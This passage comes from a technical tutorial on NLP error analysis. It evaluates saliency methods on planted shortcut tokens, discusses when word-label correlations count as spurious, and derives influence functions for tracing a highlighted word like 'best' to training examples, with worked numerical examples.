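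They tried the three shortcuts on SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, which makes nine tests per model. The models were BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text word by word. They measured precision, which is the share of planted tokens among the top one or two words of the map, depending on how many tokens the shortcut has.

| Saliency score | BERT, one-token shortcuts | BERT, all nine tests | LSTM, one-token shortcuts | LSTM, all nine tests |
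|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Mean of the gradient's entries | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.29–0.59 | 1.00 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients (logits; mask or unknown-word token as baseline) | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.99 | 1.00 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME (3,000 altered copies) | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

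The second row matters most for *Pair the Dots*, which scores words by the plain sum. The mean is that sum divided by the number of dimensions, so it ranks words in exactly the same order. On BERT, the mean ranked a single planted token first in only about four texts out of ten, although that token alone decided the label. The token's average rank was 12th or 13th in SST-2 sentences of about 20 tokens, no better than in a random order. Since it came first so often, it must also have often ranked near the bottom to average 12th. This would be expected if the gradient is large but the sign of its sum is arbitrary, which is the weakness of adding up the entries.

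Gradient × input has a stronger theoretical justification, but that did not help on BERT. It found the single planted token in only 29% of SST-2 texts and ranked it 17th on average. Integrated gradients had the same precision with a zero vector as the baseline, but using BERT's mask token instead raised it to 71%. The choice of baseline, which many users leave at its default, can therefore determine whether the map is useful.

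The gradient norm did best on BERT by a wide margin, but it has no sign, so it can't show which label the planted cause favoured. A developer could use the norm to pick out suspect words and then mask each one to see which label it made more likely.

On the LSTM, by contrast, gradient × input was perfect on one-token shortcuts, while the L2 norm found the planted token in only 37% of the toxicity comments. Even gradient × input dropped to 0.35 on IMDB when the shortcut needed a second token. Some saliency variants work very well on some models, but a good result on one model or one kind of shortcut does not guarantee a good result on another. Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm only for BERT and simple combinations of tokens.

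These figures also depend on choices that the table does not show. Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who also averaged the gradient's entries, had found single planted tokens in SST-2 only 12 to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this low rate to the averaging, but their own averaged gradients reached 41% on the same dataset, so something else must have contributed.

In a variant of the experiment that comes close to error analysis, Bastings and colleagues chose planted tokens that contradicted the text's original label, for example by putting the token for "negative" into a favourable review. The model's answer is then wrong about the review itself, and the planted token is the cause. The results were very similar to those in the table. This is encouraging for the norm, but the errors were artificial, and all the figures come from a single training run per model. The planted tokens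 also had no meaning of their own and always determined the label. A natural cause such as the word "best", which only tends to occur in praise, is weaker and may be harder to find.

### Tests on images

Other widely cited tests used image classifiers. Their numbers do not carry over to text, but many of the formulas are the same. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the top layer, and checked whether the maps changed. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. If a map stays the same in either test, it cannot show what the model learned.

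Plain gradients changed when the network's weights became random, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the layers, hardly changed. For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the signed rankings of the pixels lost all correlation with the original almost at once, but the bird in the photograph stayed recognizable because multiplying by the input copies the input's outlines into the map. Something similar could happen in text, where a word with a large embedding may keep a large product whatever the network has learned.

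*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged *Sanity Checks*, finding that the outcome of its tests depends on the task. When an image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed as well as the plain gradient did. Passing also only means that a map depends on the model. The plain gradient passed, but adding up its entries did badly on the planted tokens.

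In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in image classifiers. They trained a network on birds that always appeared against the sky and dogs that always appeared in a bamboo forest. The saliency maps generally highlighted the background, as they should. They then mislabelled 10% of the training images. The map of a mislabelled image looked much the same as the map from a network that had learned the correct label, with a similarity between 0.73 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical. So a map may reveal a misleading feature but give no sign that mislabelled training examples caused an error.

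Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested saliency maps for the case where the user does not know what to look for. They put a hospital tag on all hand X-rays of one age group and trained a network that learned to rely on the tag. They also trained a second network that ignored it, and compared both networks' maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

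| Plain gradient maps of tagged images | Network that relied on the tag | Network that ignored the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, similarity to the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Dog photographs, similarity to the ideal map | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The maps highlighted the tag nearly as strongly when the network did not use it as when it did, and on the dog photographs even more strongly. A feature can stand out in a map simply because it is conspicuous. If this also holds for text, an odd word's place at the top of a map is weak evidence that the model relied on it.

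When the images contained no tag, the maps did not show users that the network relied on it. Even users who knew about the blurred background found it hard to detect. The nearest equivalents in text are features such as length or style, which highlighted words cannot show. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may detect unknown signals.

Based on these results, Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing the map on inputs that contain the suspected signal, and for the label that the signal favours. Wrong-label saliency follows this advice when an artifact caused the error, because the misclassified text contains the artifact and the wrong label is the one it favours. Developers still have to recognize the artifact when they see it.

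All these tests assume that nobody has tampered with the model. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone can alter a BERT classifier so that its gradient maps highlight irrelevant words while almost all its predictions stay the same, though integrated gradients mostly withstood the manipulation. This mainly concerns people who audit someone else's model.

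### Evaluations since 2025

Some recent work on language models with billions of parameters still tests saliency maps by removing words. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) masked the top-ranked tokens in inputs to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including IMDB reviews, and compared gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients with a new method. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) also measured faithfulness by altering the input, and its new method won all 40 comparisons on two of its datasets. In both papers, the people who ran the evaluation had also designed one of the methods being compared. Tests based on removal also favour scores that predict the effect of removing words, and the altered inputs may be unlike anything the model saw in training.

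*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features, alongside integrated gradients and gradient × input. The features were patterns inside a language model rather than input words, so the results apply to text classifiers only by analogy. The attribution methods agreed with one another, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but agreed poorly with the effects measured by switching features off or strengthening them. Two maps that highlight the same word may therefore share a flaw, so their agreement should not count as a second piece of evidence.

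The study also used pairs of texts that differed by a small edit affecting the sentiment. The methods located insertions with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but scored only 0.52 on deletions. A saliency map is therefore unlikely to reveal errors that come from missing evidence, as with the errors in Tan and colleagues' study in which the model gave a relevant word too little weight.

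### What to conclude about "best"

For a fine-tuned BERT classifier, it is reasonable to first suspect a word whose gradient norm stands out. The sum that Meng and colleagues used gives a much weaker reason to suspect "best", since on BERT it usually failed to rank even a planted, decisive word first. "Best" is convincing largely because a reader can see how it might mislead a model, but that only makes it plausible, and a map that faithfully shows what the model relied on need not look plausible.

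The map also doesn't rule out that other words mattered. "Enjoying" could score near zero and still be enough to keep the review positive once "best" is gone. So the map doesn't justify the claim that the model would have labelled the review negative without "best". Masking the word is a first check on that prediction.

It makes sense to run this check before tracing anything to the training set, because tracing returns a ranked list of training sentences for any word, including one that had nothing to do with the error.

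## When a highlighted word is one the model should not rely on

Suppose masking confirms the map, and the model labels the film review correctly once "best" is removed. Meng and colleagues go further and say the model should not focus on the region that is salient for the wrong label. This is a claim about how a good model would behave, which neither a gradient nor a masking test measures.

Their argument seems to run as follows:

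1. The model gave the text a wrong label.
2. Of all the words in the text, this one did most to raise the score for that label.
3. A model should not rely on a word that does most to raise the score for a wrong label.
4. So the model should not rely on this word.

Step 1 requires the gold label to be right, and step 2 requires the map to be faithful. The conclusion also depends on step 3, which Meng and colleagues never state. Step 3 is false as a general rule, because good evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer. If 90% of the reviews that contain "best" are favourable, a model that treats the word as a sign of praise will get some of the other 10% wrong, and "best" may well rank highest in the wrong-label map each time.

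In the simplified review from earlier, "best" adds 2.0 to the positive logit and "lowering" adds 1.2 to the negative one. If a developer acts on step 4 and cuts the weight of "best" to 1.1, the model labels that review correctly. But it then mislabels another review, "the best film of the year, though slow", in which "slow" adds 1.5 to the negative logit. The model labeled this second review correctly when "best" still added 2.0.

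Raising the weight of "lowering" to 2.1 would also correct the prediction for the first review, without affecting the second. A better repair than either would make the contribution of "best" depend on the neighbouring words, so that it adds almost nothing before "way to" and the full 2.0 before "film". The wrong-label map is the same whichever repair is right.

We can still make the weaker claim that "best" should have counted for less in this particular review. Meng and colleagues nearly say this when they explain that the model cannot fully distinguish the praise in "another best of the year selection" from the neutral sense in "the best way". Their explanation is convincing, but it relies on knowledge of English, not on the saliency scores.

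### Four kinds of error

At least four kinds of error can put a word at the top of a wrong-label map. Of the examples in the table, only the review containing "the best way" is real.

| Kind of error | Example | Top of the wrong-label map | Top of the gold-label map |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model relied on an irrelevant word | "Spielberg's new film is dull", labelled positive | "Spielberg" | "dull" |
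| The model misread a relevant word | "The best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film…", labelled positive | "best" | words about low expectations |
| The model neglected the decisive words | "I expected a good film and got the opposite", labelled positive | "good" | nothing with a sizeable score |
| The gold label is wrong or disputable | "Bleak, and I loved every minute", labelled positive against a gold label of negative | "loved" | "bleak" |

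Step 3 holds only for the irrelevant word, the director's name. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) give this example in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* and point out that replacing the name does not change the review's sentiment. "Good" and "best" are relevant words, and "loved" is a sound reason for the label the model chose.

The maps for "Spielberg", "best" and "loved" look alike, with one high-scoring word on each side, so a reader has to know what the words mean to tell the three errors apart. Neglect looks different because the gold-label map is nearly empty, but the reader still has to notice that "opposite" should have scored high but didn't.

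Disputable labels are common enough to matter. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which introduced HANS, discusses the premise "The actor was helped by the judge" with the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge". The actor may also have helped the judge, which makes the pair neutral. But the premise suggests that he didn't, which would fit annotators' loose definition of contradiction. McCoy and colleagues found the distinction between neutral and contradiction unclear so often that they gave HANS only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. With three labels, a model could be marked wrong for an answer that many people would accept.

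The review about "the best way" does not fit neatly into one row. Meng and colleagues' wrong-label column points to a misread word. The gold-label column, with sentences such as "low comedy doesn't come much lower", leaves open whether the model also neglected "lowering your expectations" by giving it far too little weight. The paper prints no scores for either column, so even the top five examples may have had only weak influence.

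The responsible words in the gold-label column aren't evidence of sound reasoning either. All but one express smallness or lowness, so the model may have learned only that such words go with bad reviews. That rule happens to give the right answer for "lowering your expectations", but it would fail on "the film never lowers its standards". The model can therefore rely on an unsound rule whether a word pushes it towards the gold label or the wrong one.

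### When a correlation counts as spurious

Step 3 needs a standard for what a model should use, and the usual candidate is that it should not use spurious correlations. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other, for instance because a third causes both. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of the height of the tides and the brightness of the night. Both follow the phases of the moon, so changing the tide would not brighten the night, but either one predicts the other quite well. A spurious correlation can therefore be useful. The word "best" shows that a correlation can also mislead the model without being spurious, since the word often does make a review favourable.

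Pezeshkpour and colleagues define an artifact in a way that suits error analysis better. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if a text *x* has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't. Let *D* be the distribution of the training data, and *D*\* an ideal distribution that represents the task itself. The feature is an artifact if *f*(*x*) correlates with the label in *D* but not in *D*\*. Sampling from *D*\* is usually far too expensive, so they suggest imagining expert annotators labeling texts from the source the classifier will face in practice.

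By this definition, "best" is not an artifact as long as reviewers in *D*\* also use it mostly for praise. The definition concerns the data, and a model does not necessarily use an artifact that the data contains. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore also ask whether using the artifact made the model's predicted probabilities differ from the true ones under *D*\*, and whether this happened for the prediction at hand.

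Whether a word is an artifact now depends on what *D*\* contains, and their own cases show that this is a matter of choice. They treat ratings such as "8/10" in IMDB reviews as an artifact because they assume that the task is to infer sentiment from prose that doesn't state it outright. But high ratings would accompany favourable reviews in any representative sample of film reviews, so the ratings are an artifact only if someone decides that *D*\* contains none.

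They faced a similar choice with a classifier of offensive tweets. They excluded words in a hate-speech lexicon from the search for artifacts because such words do indicate toxicity. They then listed "white" and "trash" among the tokens the model surprisingly relied on. Together the two words form an insult, so another analyst might have counted them as relevant.

### Should any single word predict a label?

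Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, set a much stricter standard that would condemn "best" after all. They argue that in a language understanding task no single feature should carry information about the label. With two labels, this means

*p*(label | word) = 0.5 for every word

Their example is "amazing", which occurs mostly in favourable reviews. Negation, sarcasm or metaphor can reverse its effect, so a competent reader would not decide on that word alone. In their view, a model that uses the correlation has learned how often people use a word rather than how words combine into meaning.

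They turn the standard into a statistical test. If a word occurs *n* times and a share *p̂* of these occurrences has a given label, then

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

where *p*₀ is the share expected without any correlation. Suppose that 60% of the reviews with "best" are positive. With 100 occurrences, *z* is 0.10 / 0.05 = 2.0. With 1,000 occurrences, it is 0.10 / 0.0158 = 6.3. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI at the 1% level and corrected for the number of tests, which puts the threshold at about 5. The same 60% is therefore an artifact in the larger dataset and not in the smaller one.

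Very common words can fail this test even if they lean only slightly towards one label. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the highest *z* for the neutral label. Models seem to pick up such leanings. Gardner and colleagues trained a model on SNLI and then tested it on single words. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest. The label's average probability was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-*z* words. They warn that a one-word input is unnatural, so the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

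How far the competency standard applies depends on what the classifier is for. Gardner and colleagues concede that using "amazing" helps a system meant to classify film reviews accurately. They object only if the aim is to build or test a machine that understands language. Most people who analyze errors want fewer of them, and for that purpose there is no reason under the standard for the classifier to stop using "best".

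Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that the standard treats different kinds of correlation as if they were the same. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive sentiment, if the reviewers happen to like pizza. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein's candidates for removal are words like "pizza", which correlate with the label but can be replaced without changing the label.

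He also showed how rarely language could meet the competency standard. Suppose favourable reviews contain either "was great" or "wasn't disappointing", and unfavourable ones either "was disappointing" or "wasn't great". If 90% of both groups avoid negation, 90% of the reviews with "great" are favourable. For "great" to carry no information, "wasn't great" would have to be as common among unfavourable reviews as "was great" is among favourable ones. For "wasn't" to carry none, negation would have to be equally common in both groups. Both conditions hold only if exactly half of the reviews in each group use negation, which doesn't happen in real writing.

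Joshi and colleagues refined the contrast between "pizza" and "amazing" with two probabilities. For a word in a text with a given label, the probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word with another that fits would change the text's true label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the word into a text with a different label would produce the given label. A director's name scores low on both. The word "not" in an inference pair often has high necessity but low sufficiency, because a reader needs it to label the pair correctly but also needs the other words.

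Both probabilities depend on the context, so they can distinguish between two uses of "best" that step 3 does not. Changing "the worst film of the year" to "the best film of the year" makes the review favourable, so "best" is sufficient there. Changing "only" to "best" in "the only way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film" leaves the review negative, so the sufficiency of "best" there is zero.

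Joshi and colleagues say a model might rely too heavily on such a word because the training data may link it to a label more closely than the task does, or because the model may have failed to learn how the word interacts with others. Both can apply at once. Negation is associated with contradiction partly because it reverses meanings and partly because crowd workers tended to write contradictions by negating the premise. According to the survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), the link created by the crowd workers' habit is absent from text written under more natural conditions. In Pezeshkpour and colleagues' terms, "not" can therefore be partly an artifact even though the model must still use it.

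A model that learns phrases instead of single words can still be misled. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows this with a toy training set of four texts, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets the competency standard. A model could still memorize the word pairs, and it would then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

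The phrase "best way" has the same problem. One of the training sentences that Meng and colleagues traced praises a film as "very silly – and in the best way". Even "the best way to" can be praise, as in "the best way to spend an evening". Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that models need default meanings for words and phrases, to use when the context doesn't make the meaning clear. A default will sometimes be wrong, and a wrong-label map will then highlight the word or phrase.

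### Faults that no single word shows

So far each fault has involved a word that one could point to. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call artifacts of this kind granular and distinguish them from abstract ones, which are patterns across the input. The standard example of an abstract artifact is lexical overlap, the shared wording that HANS was built around. McCoy and colleagues give two premises for the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge":

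- "The judge was paid by the actor" (entailment)
- "The actor was paid by the judge" (non-entailment)

The two premises contain exactly the same words. A model that relies only on word overlap might compute its entailment logit as 3 times the share of hypothesis words found in the premise. All five hypothesis words appear in both premises, so the logit is 3 for both pairs. Masking "actor", "paid" or "judge" in the premise leaves four of the five and lowers the logit by 0.6. Masking "was", "by" or one "the" changes nothing. The saliency map is therefore the same whether the prediction is right or wrong, and it highlights three words that a competent reader would also need.

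Nobody could call "actor", "paid" or "judge" a word the model should not rely on. The only possible clue in the map is the zero for "was" and "by", the words that show who paid whom. Pezeshkpour and colleagues note that even a successful saliency map of a HANS example may highlight every word in the hypothesis. Training pairs are more helpful because some of their hypothesis words do not overlap with the premise.

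Han and colleagues found that, in their sentiment classifier, training examples containing the test text's most salient word tended to influence the prediction more than those containing a word of middling saliency. They found no such tendency in their natural language inference model, and if anything the opposite. Tracing a single highlighted word to the training set is therefore less likely to reveal the cause of an error in natural language inference than in sentiment classification.

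Error analysis also misses most uses of a rule like overlap, because the rule is usually right. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it. A model that followed the rule would be right on 89% of these pairs, and error analysis would not examine any of those correct answers. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise but not the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" paired with "I care". The model could handle those with a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

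The errors on HANS may not all be due to overlap. Joshi and colleagues tested models on high-overlap pairs that are not entailments, taken from either HANS or MNLI's held-out data.

| Model | Correct on HANS pairs | Correct on MNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa (large), a later variant of BERT | 56.2% | 93.6% |

If overlap alone drove the predictions, both columns should be low. Joshi and colleagues point out that HANS requires knowledge of constructions that are rare in MNLI, including some passives. A wrong answer on a passive could therefore come from relying on overlap or from ignoring the words that mark the passive. But unfamiliar constructions can't explain every error. In McCoy and colleagues' test, BERT got 0% of the simplest swaps right, such as "The judge called the lawyer" paired with "The lawyer called the judge".

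Overlap is also evidence a model should use. If the hypothesis is "The teacher paid the doctor" and the premise mentions no teacher, the missing word is a good reason to reject entailment. When Joshi and colleagues removed the information about overlap from RoBERTa's internal representations, its accuracy dropped sharply on high-overlap pairs that are not entailments, where overlap is misleading. Removing the information about a planted "!!", which is irrelevant to inference, made little difference.

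### Who decides, and on what evidence

Researchers use several standards to decide whether a correlation is spurious. Bell and Wang examined 65 papers on spurious correlations and found that very few relied on a formal causal definition. Most asked instead whether the correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds on new data, whether a human would use it, or whether using it does harm.

These tests can conflict. For the review about "the best way", relying on "best" generally passes the tests of relevance and new data but fails the comparison with a human reader, who would recognize the idiom. For the toxicity classifier, harm may matter more than the other tests. A developer could forbid the use of features of African American English, even if they correlated with the toxic label in new data, because the errors would affect one group of speakers.

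Eisenstein argues that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task. Automatic tests also require this knowledge. An invariance test, for example, changes some property of a text and checks whether the prediction stays the same, but an analyst must first choose a property that should not matter.

Whoever defines the task and answers for the classifier's use has to decide whether the model should rely on a word, and the evidence has to come from outside the model. A second group of annotators can read the text without seeing the gold label. Counts from the texts the classifier will be used on, rather than from the training set, show whether a correlation holds there. To find out whether a word matters in its context, one can replace it and ask people to label the new text. Joshi and colleagues consider this labor-intensive because someone has to read every altered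 example.

A single substitution is enough for "best" in this review, and few people would dispute the result. Relabelling will not help with ratings in film reviews until someone decides whether the classifier should use them.

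## Tracing the highlighted word to training examples

If masking confirms that "best" made the model classify the film review as positive, the next step is to find the training examples that led the model to rely on the word. The direct method is to leave out one example, retrain the model, and measure how far the saliency of "best" falls. Repeating this for each of the 10,000 sentences that Han and colleagues used would take 10,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the same changes from the trained model, without retraining it. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small datasets, and Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

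### Deriving the formula

Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimize the average loss *R*(θ) = (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*z*ᵢ, θ), where each *z*ᵢ is a text with its label. Koh and Liang give one example *z* a small extra weight ε, which leads to slightly different parameters:

θ_ε = the θ that minimizes *R*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ)

The influence of *z* on the parameters is the rate at which θ_ε moves as ε grows from zero. It follows in four steps:

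1. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇*R*(θ_ε) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ_ε) = 0.
2. For a small ε, the change Δ = θ_ε − θ̂ is small too. A straight-line approximation turns the condition into ∇*R*(θ̂) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂) + *H*Δ ≈ 0. Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *R*. Another term, of order ε², drops out.
3. ∇*R*(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ minimizes *R*. This leaves Δ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).
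4. Dividing by ε gives dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹∇θ*L*(*z*).

The saliency *s*(*x*) of a word depends on the parameters, so the chain rule gives the influence of *z* on it:

*I*(*z*, *s*) = −∇θ*s*(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇θ*L*(*z*)

The factor ∇θ*L*(*z*) is the direction in which the loss on *z* rises fastest. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which is why the formula has a minus sign. The vector is long when the model fits *z* badly, so examples with a high loss have more influence, and Koh and Liang warn that outliers can dominate. The factor *H*⁻¹ accounts for how the other examples limit this movement. The parameters can move far in directions where the total loss is nearly flat, but not where it curves steeply. The factor ∇θ*s*(*x*) converts the parameters' movement into a change in the word's saliency.

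A positive result means that more weight on *z* would raise the saliency. For wrong-label saliency, the examples with the largest positive values are therefore the ones to suspect. Sign conventions differ between papers and are easy to confuse. Koh and Liang's influence on the loss is positive for harmful examples, while Han and colleagues reverse the sign so that a positive value means the example supports the prediction.

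The derivation assumes a smooth, strictly convex loss and a model trained to the minimum of that loss. *Concept Influence* (2026) still starts from the same assumptions, but a fine-tuned BERT classifier doesn't meet them. Retraining checks can test how much this matters.

Any quantity that varies smoothly with the parameters can replace *s*. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) defines influence for any such quantity, and *Concept-TRAK* (2025) defines it for any measure of performance. Tracing something inside the model is still unusual. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces internal units of language models and describes the influence of training data on intermediate components as largely unexplored.

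The quantity must be a single number for the examples to be ranked. Meng and colleagues put the whole gradient **w** into the formula, which gives several hundred numbers per training example. Adding them up would match their definition of *s*(*x*), but other ways of combining them can reverse the ranking. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "best" has the gradient (0.4, −0.3) and the embedding (2, 1). Suppose training example A has an influence of (0.1, 0.1) on this gradient and example B has an influence of (0.1, −0.1).

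| Saliency score | Influence of A | Influence of B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the gradient | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Gradient × input (embedding fixed) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Training example A ranks first when the word's score is the sum or the product, and training example B ranks first when it is the norm. The score used to pick out the word should also be the one traced to training examples, because otherwise the ranking explains a different score.

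### A model small enough to retrain

A linear model with two features, "best" and "lowering", shows the formula at work. Each feature is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it does not. The model adds up the weights of the words present, and a total above zero means "positive". The labels are +1 and −1, and the loss is half the squared difference between score and label. There are four training texts:

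| Training text | Label | Score | Influence on the weight of "best" | Predicted change if removed | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "best" | +1 | 0.8 | +0.32 | −0.08 | −0.133 |
| 2: "best" | +1 | 0.8 | +0.32 | −0.08 | −0.133 |
| 3: "best", "lowering" | −1 | −0.6 | −0.32 | +0.08 | +0.200 |
| 4: "lowering" | −1 | −1.4 | −0.32 | +0.08 | +0.200 |

The loss is lowest when "best" has a weight of 0.8 and "lowering" has a weight of −1.4. A negative test text that contains only "best" therefore gets a score of +0.8 and the wrong label. In a linear model, the derivative of the score with respect to a feature is the feature's weight, so the saliency of "best" is 0.8 and ∇θ*s* = (1, 0).

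The Hessian has the rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5), because three of the four texts contain "best", two contain "lowering" and one contains both. Multiplying its inverse by (1, 0) gives (1.6, −0.8). The score of text 1 is 0.2 below its label, so the gradient of its loss is (−0.2, 0), and its influence is

−(1.6 × (−0.2) + (−0.8) × 0) = +0.32

Text 4 affects the weight of "best" without containing the word. The model scores text 4 at −1.4, below its label of −1, so giving it more weight in training would raise the weight of "lowering" towards −1. That would raise the score of text 3, which is already too high, and the weight of "best" would have to fall to compensate. The Hessian accounts for this indirect effect. Similarly, in Koh and Liang's experiment on handwritten digits, leaving out *H*⁻¹ made every training image with the same label as the test image appear helpful, though many were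 harmful.

Removing an example takes its weight in the average from 1/*n* to zero, which corresponds to ε = −1/*n*. For text 1 this gives −0.32/4 = −0.08. Meng and colleagues write in one place that removal corresponds to ε = −1, but their next approximation correctly uses −1/*n*. With ε = −1, the weight of text 1 would be −0.75, so training would increase the error on it and the objective would have no minimum. The mistake doesn't change rankings, because it multiplies every value by the same constant.

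Retraining without text 1 lowers the weight of "best" to 0.667, a change of −0.133 instead of the predicted −0.08. The two differ because the formula uses the curvature of all four texts, but removing a text also removes its share of the curvature. In least-squares regression, the exact change is the predicted one divided by 1 − *h*, where *h* is the text's leverage, a measure of how strongly its label affects its own score. Text 1 has a leverage of 0.4, and −0.08/0.6 = −0.133. Texts 3 and 4 have a leverage of 0.6, so the formula underestimates them more. Removing either of them therefore has a larger effect than removing text 1 or 2, even though the formula gives all four texts influences of the same size.

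The average leverage in such a regression is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, so the gap is small with two features and thousands of texts. It may not be small for a network with more parameters than training examples.

Koh and Liang also traced an error whose cause they had planted. They removed 20 of the 24 children under ten from data on 20,000 diabetic patients, then trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) to predict which patients would return to hospital. Three of the remaining four children had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. The weight of the feature "child" did not stand out, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights. But for a misclassified child picked at random, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential example. The cause of this error was unusually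 concentrated in a few examples, whereas the weight of a common word like "best" probably comes from many sentences that each contribute a little.

### Influence on saliency and influence on the loss

Koh and Liang trace the loss on the test text, where Meng and colleagues trace the saliency of a word. In the linear model the two rankings agree for a text that contains only "best", because its score is the weight of "best". They differ as soon as the test text also contains "lowering":

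| Training text | Influence on the weight of "best" | Influence on the score of a text with both words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2: "best", labelled +1 | +0.32 each | +0.16 each |
| 3: "best", "lowering", labelled −1 | −0.32 | −0.96 |
| 4: "lowering", labelled −1 | −0.32 | +0.64 |

Text 4 does most to raise the positive score, because it keeps "lowering" from becoming even more negative. Someone tracing the score would put it first, while someone tracing "best" would put it last, tied with text 3. (With this loss, tracing the test loss gives the same order as tracing the score, or its exact reverse.)

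In a network, the saliency of a word also depends on the other words, so when saliency is computed from probabilities, a training example's influence on it can have a misleading sign. Suppose that in the simplified film review, where "best" adds 2.0 to the positive logit, a training example taught the model to add another 0.5 for "enjoying". The probability of the wrong label would rise from 0.69 to 0.79, but gradient × input for "best" would fall from 0.43 to 0.34 because the softmax is flatter at the higher probability. The example's influence on the saliency of "best" would be negative even though it made the error worse. Tracing the derivative of the logit avoids this problem, since that derivative stays at 2.0.

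Han and colleagues removed the most salient word from a test sentence and ranked the training examples again by their influence on the prediction. On average, 65% of the top ten examples stayed in the top ten in sentiment classification, and 46% did in natural language inference. Many of the most influential examples therefore don't depend on the most salient word for their rank. When a word of middling saliency was removed instead, the figures were 84% and 79%.

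Influence functions can also trace the effect of removing a word, which is closer to the goal of error analysis. The effect is the wrong label's probability with the word minus its probability without it. Both probabilities depend smoothly on the parameters, so a training example's influence on the effect is its influence on the first probability minus its influence on the second. This method needs no derivative with respect to the embeddings and avoids the debate over which gradient score to use. It also meets Meng and colleagues' condition that the saliency method be differentiable.

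### Multiplying by the inverse Hessian

The last four layers of BERT's base version have roughly 28 million parameters, so their Hessian would have about 800 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it. They compute **t** = *H*⁻¹∇θ*s* once for the test text, and then each training example needs only its own gradient and one dot product. (They use the gradient of the test loss as the starting vector. For saliency, one replaces it with ∇θ*s*, which takes an extra backward pass through the saliency calculation.)

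Their method relies on Hessian-vector products. The product *H***v** is the derivative of the number ∇*R* · **v** with respect to the parameters, and software can compute it for one example in about the time an ordinary gradient takes. One way to get from such products to *H*⁻¹**v** is conjugate gradients, which treats the problem as a minimization but goes through the whole training set at every step. Koh and Liang found a sampling method faster. Han and colleagues, who also used it, call it LiSSA. It starts from **t**₀ = **v** and repeats

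**t**ⱼ = **v** + **t**ⱼ₋₁ − *H***t**ⱼ₋₁

When **t** stops changing, *H***t** = **v**, so **t** is the vector required. LiSSA estimates each product from one training example or a small batch, which makes the steps cheap but noisy. In the linear model, with the exact Hessian, the influences develop as follows:

| Step | **t** | Texts 1 and 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | +0.20 | −0.40 | 0 |
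| 1 | (1.25, −0.25) | +0.25 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| 2 | (1.375, −0.438) | +0.275 | −0.375 | −0.175 |
| 5 | (1.537, −0.698) | +0.307 | −0.336 | −0.279 |
| 10 | (1.592, −0.788) | +0.318 | −0.322 | −0.315 |
| Limit | (1.6, −0.8) | +0.32 | −0.32 | −0.32 |

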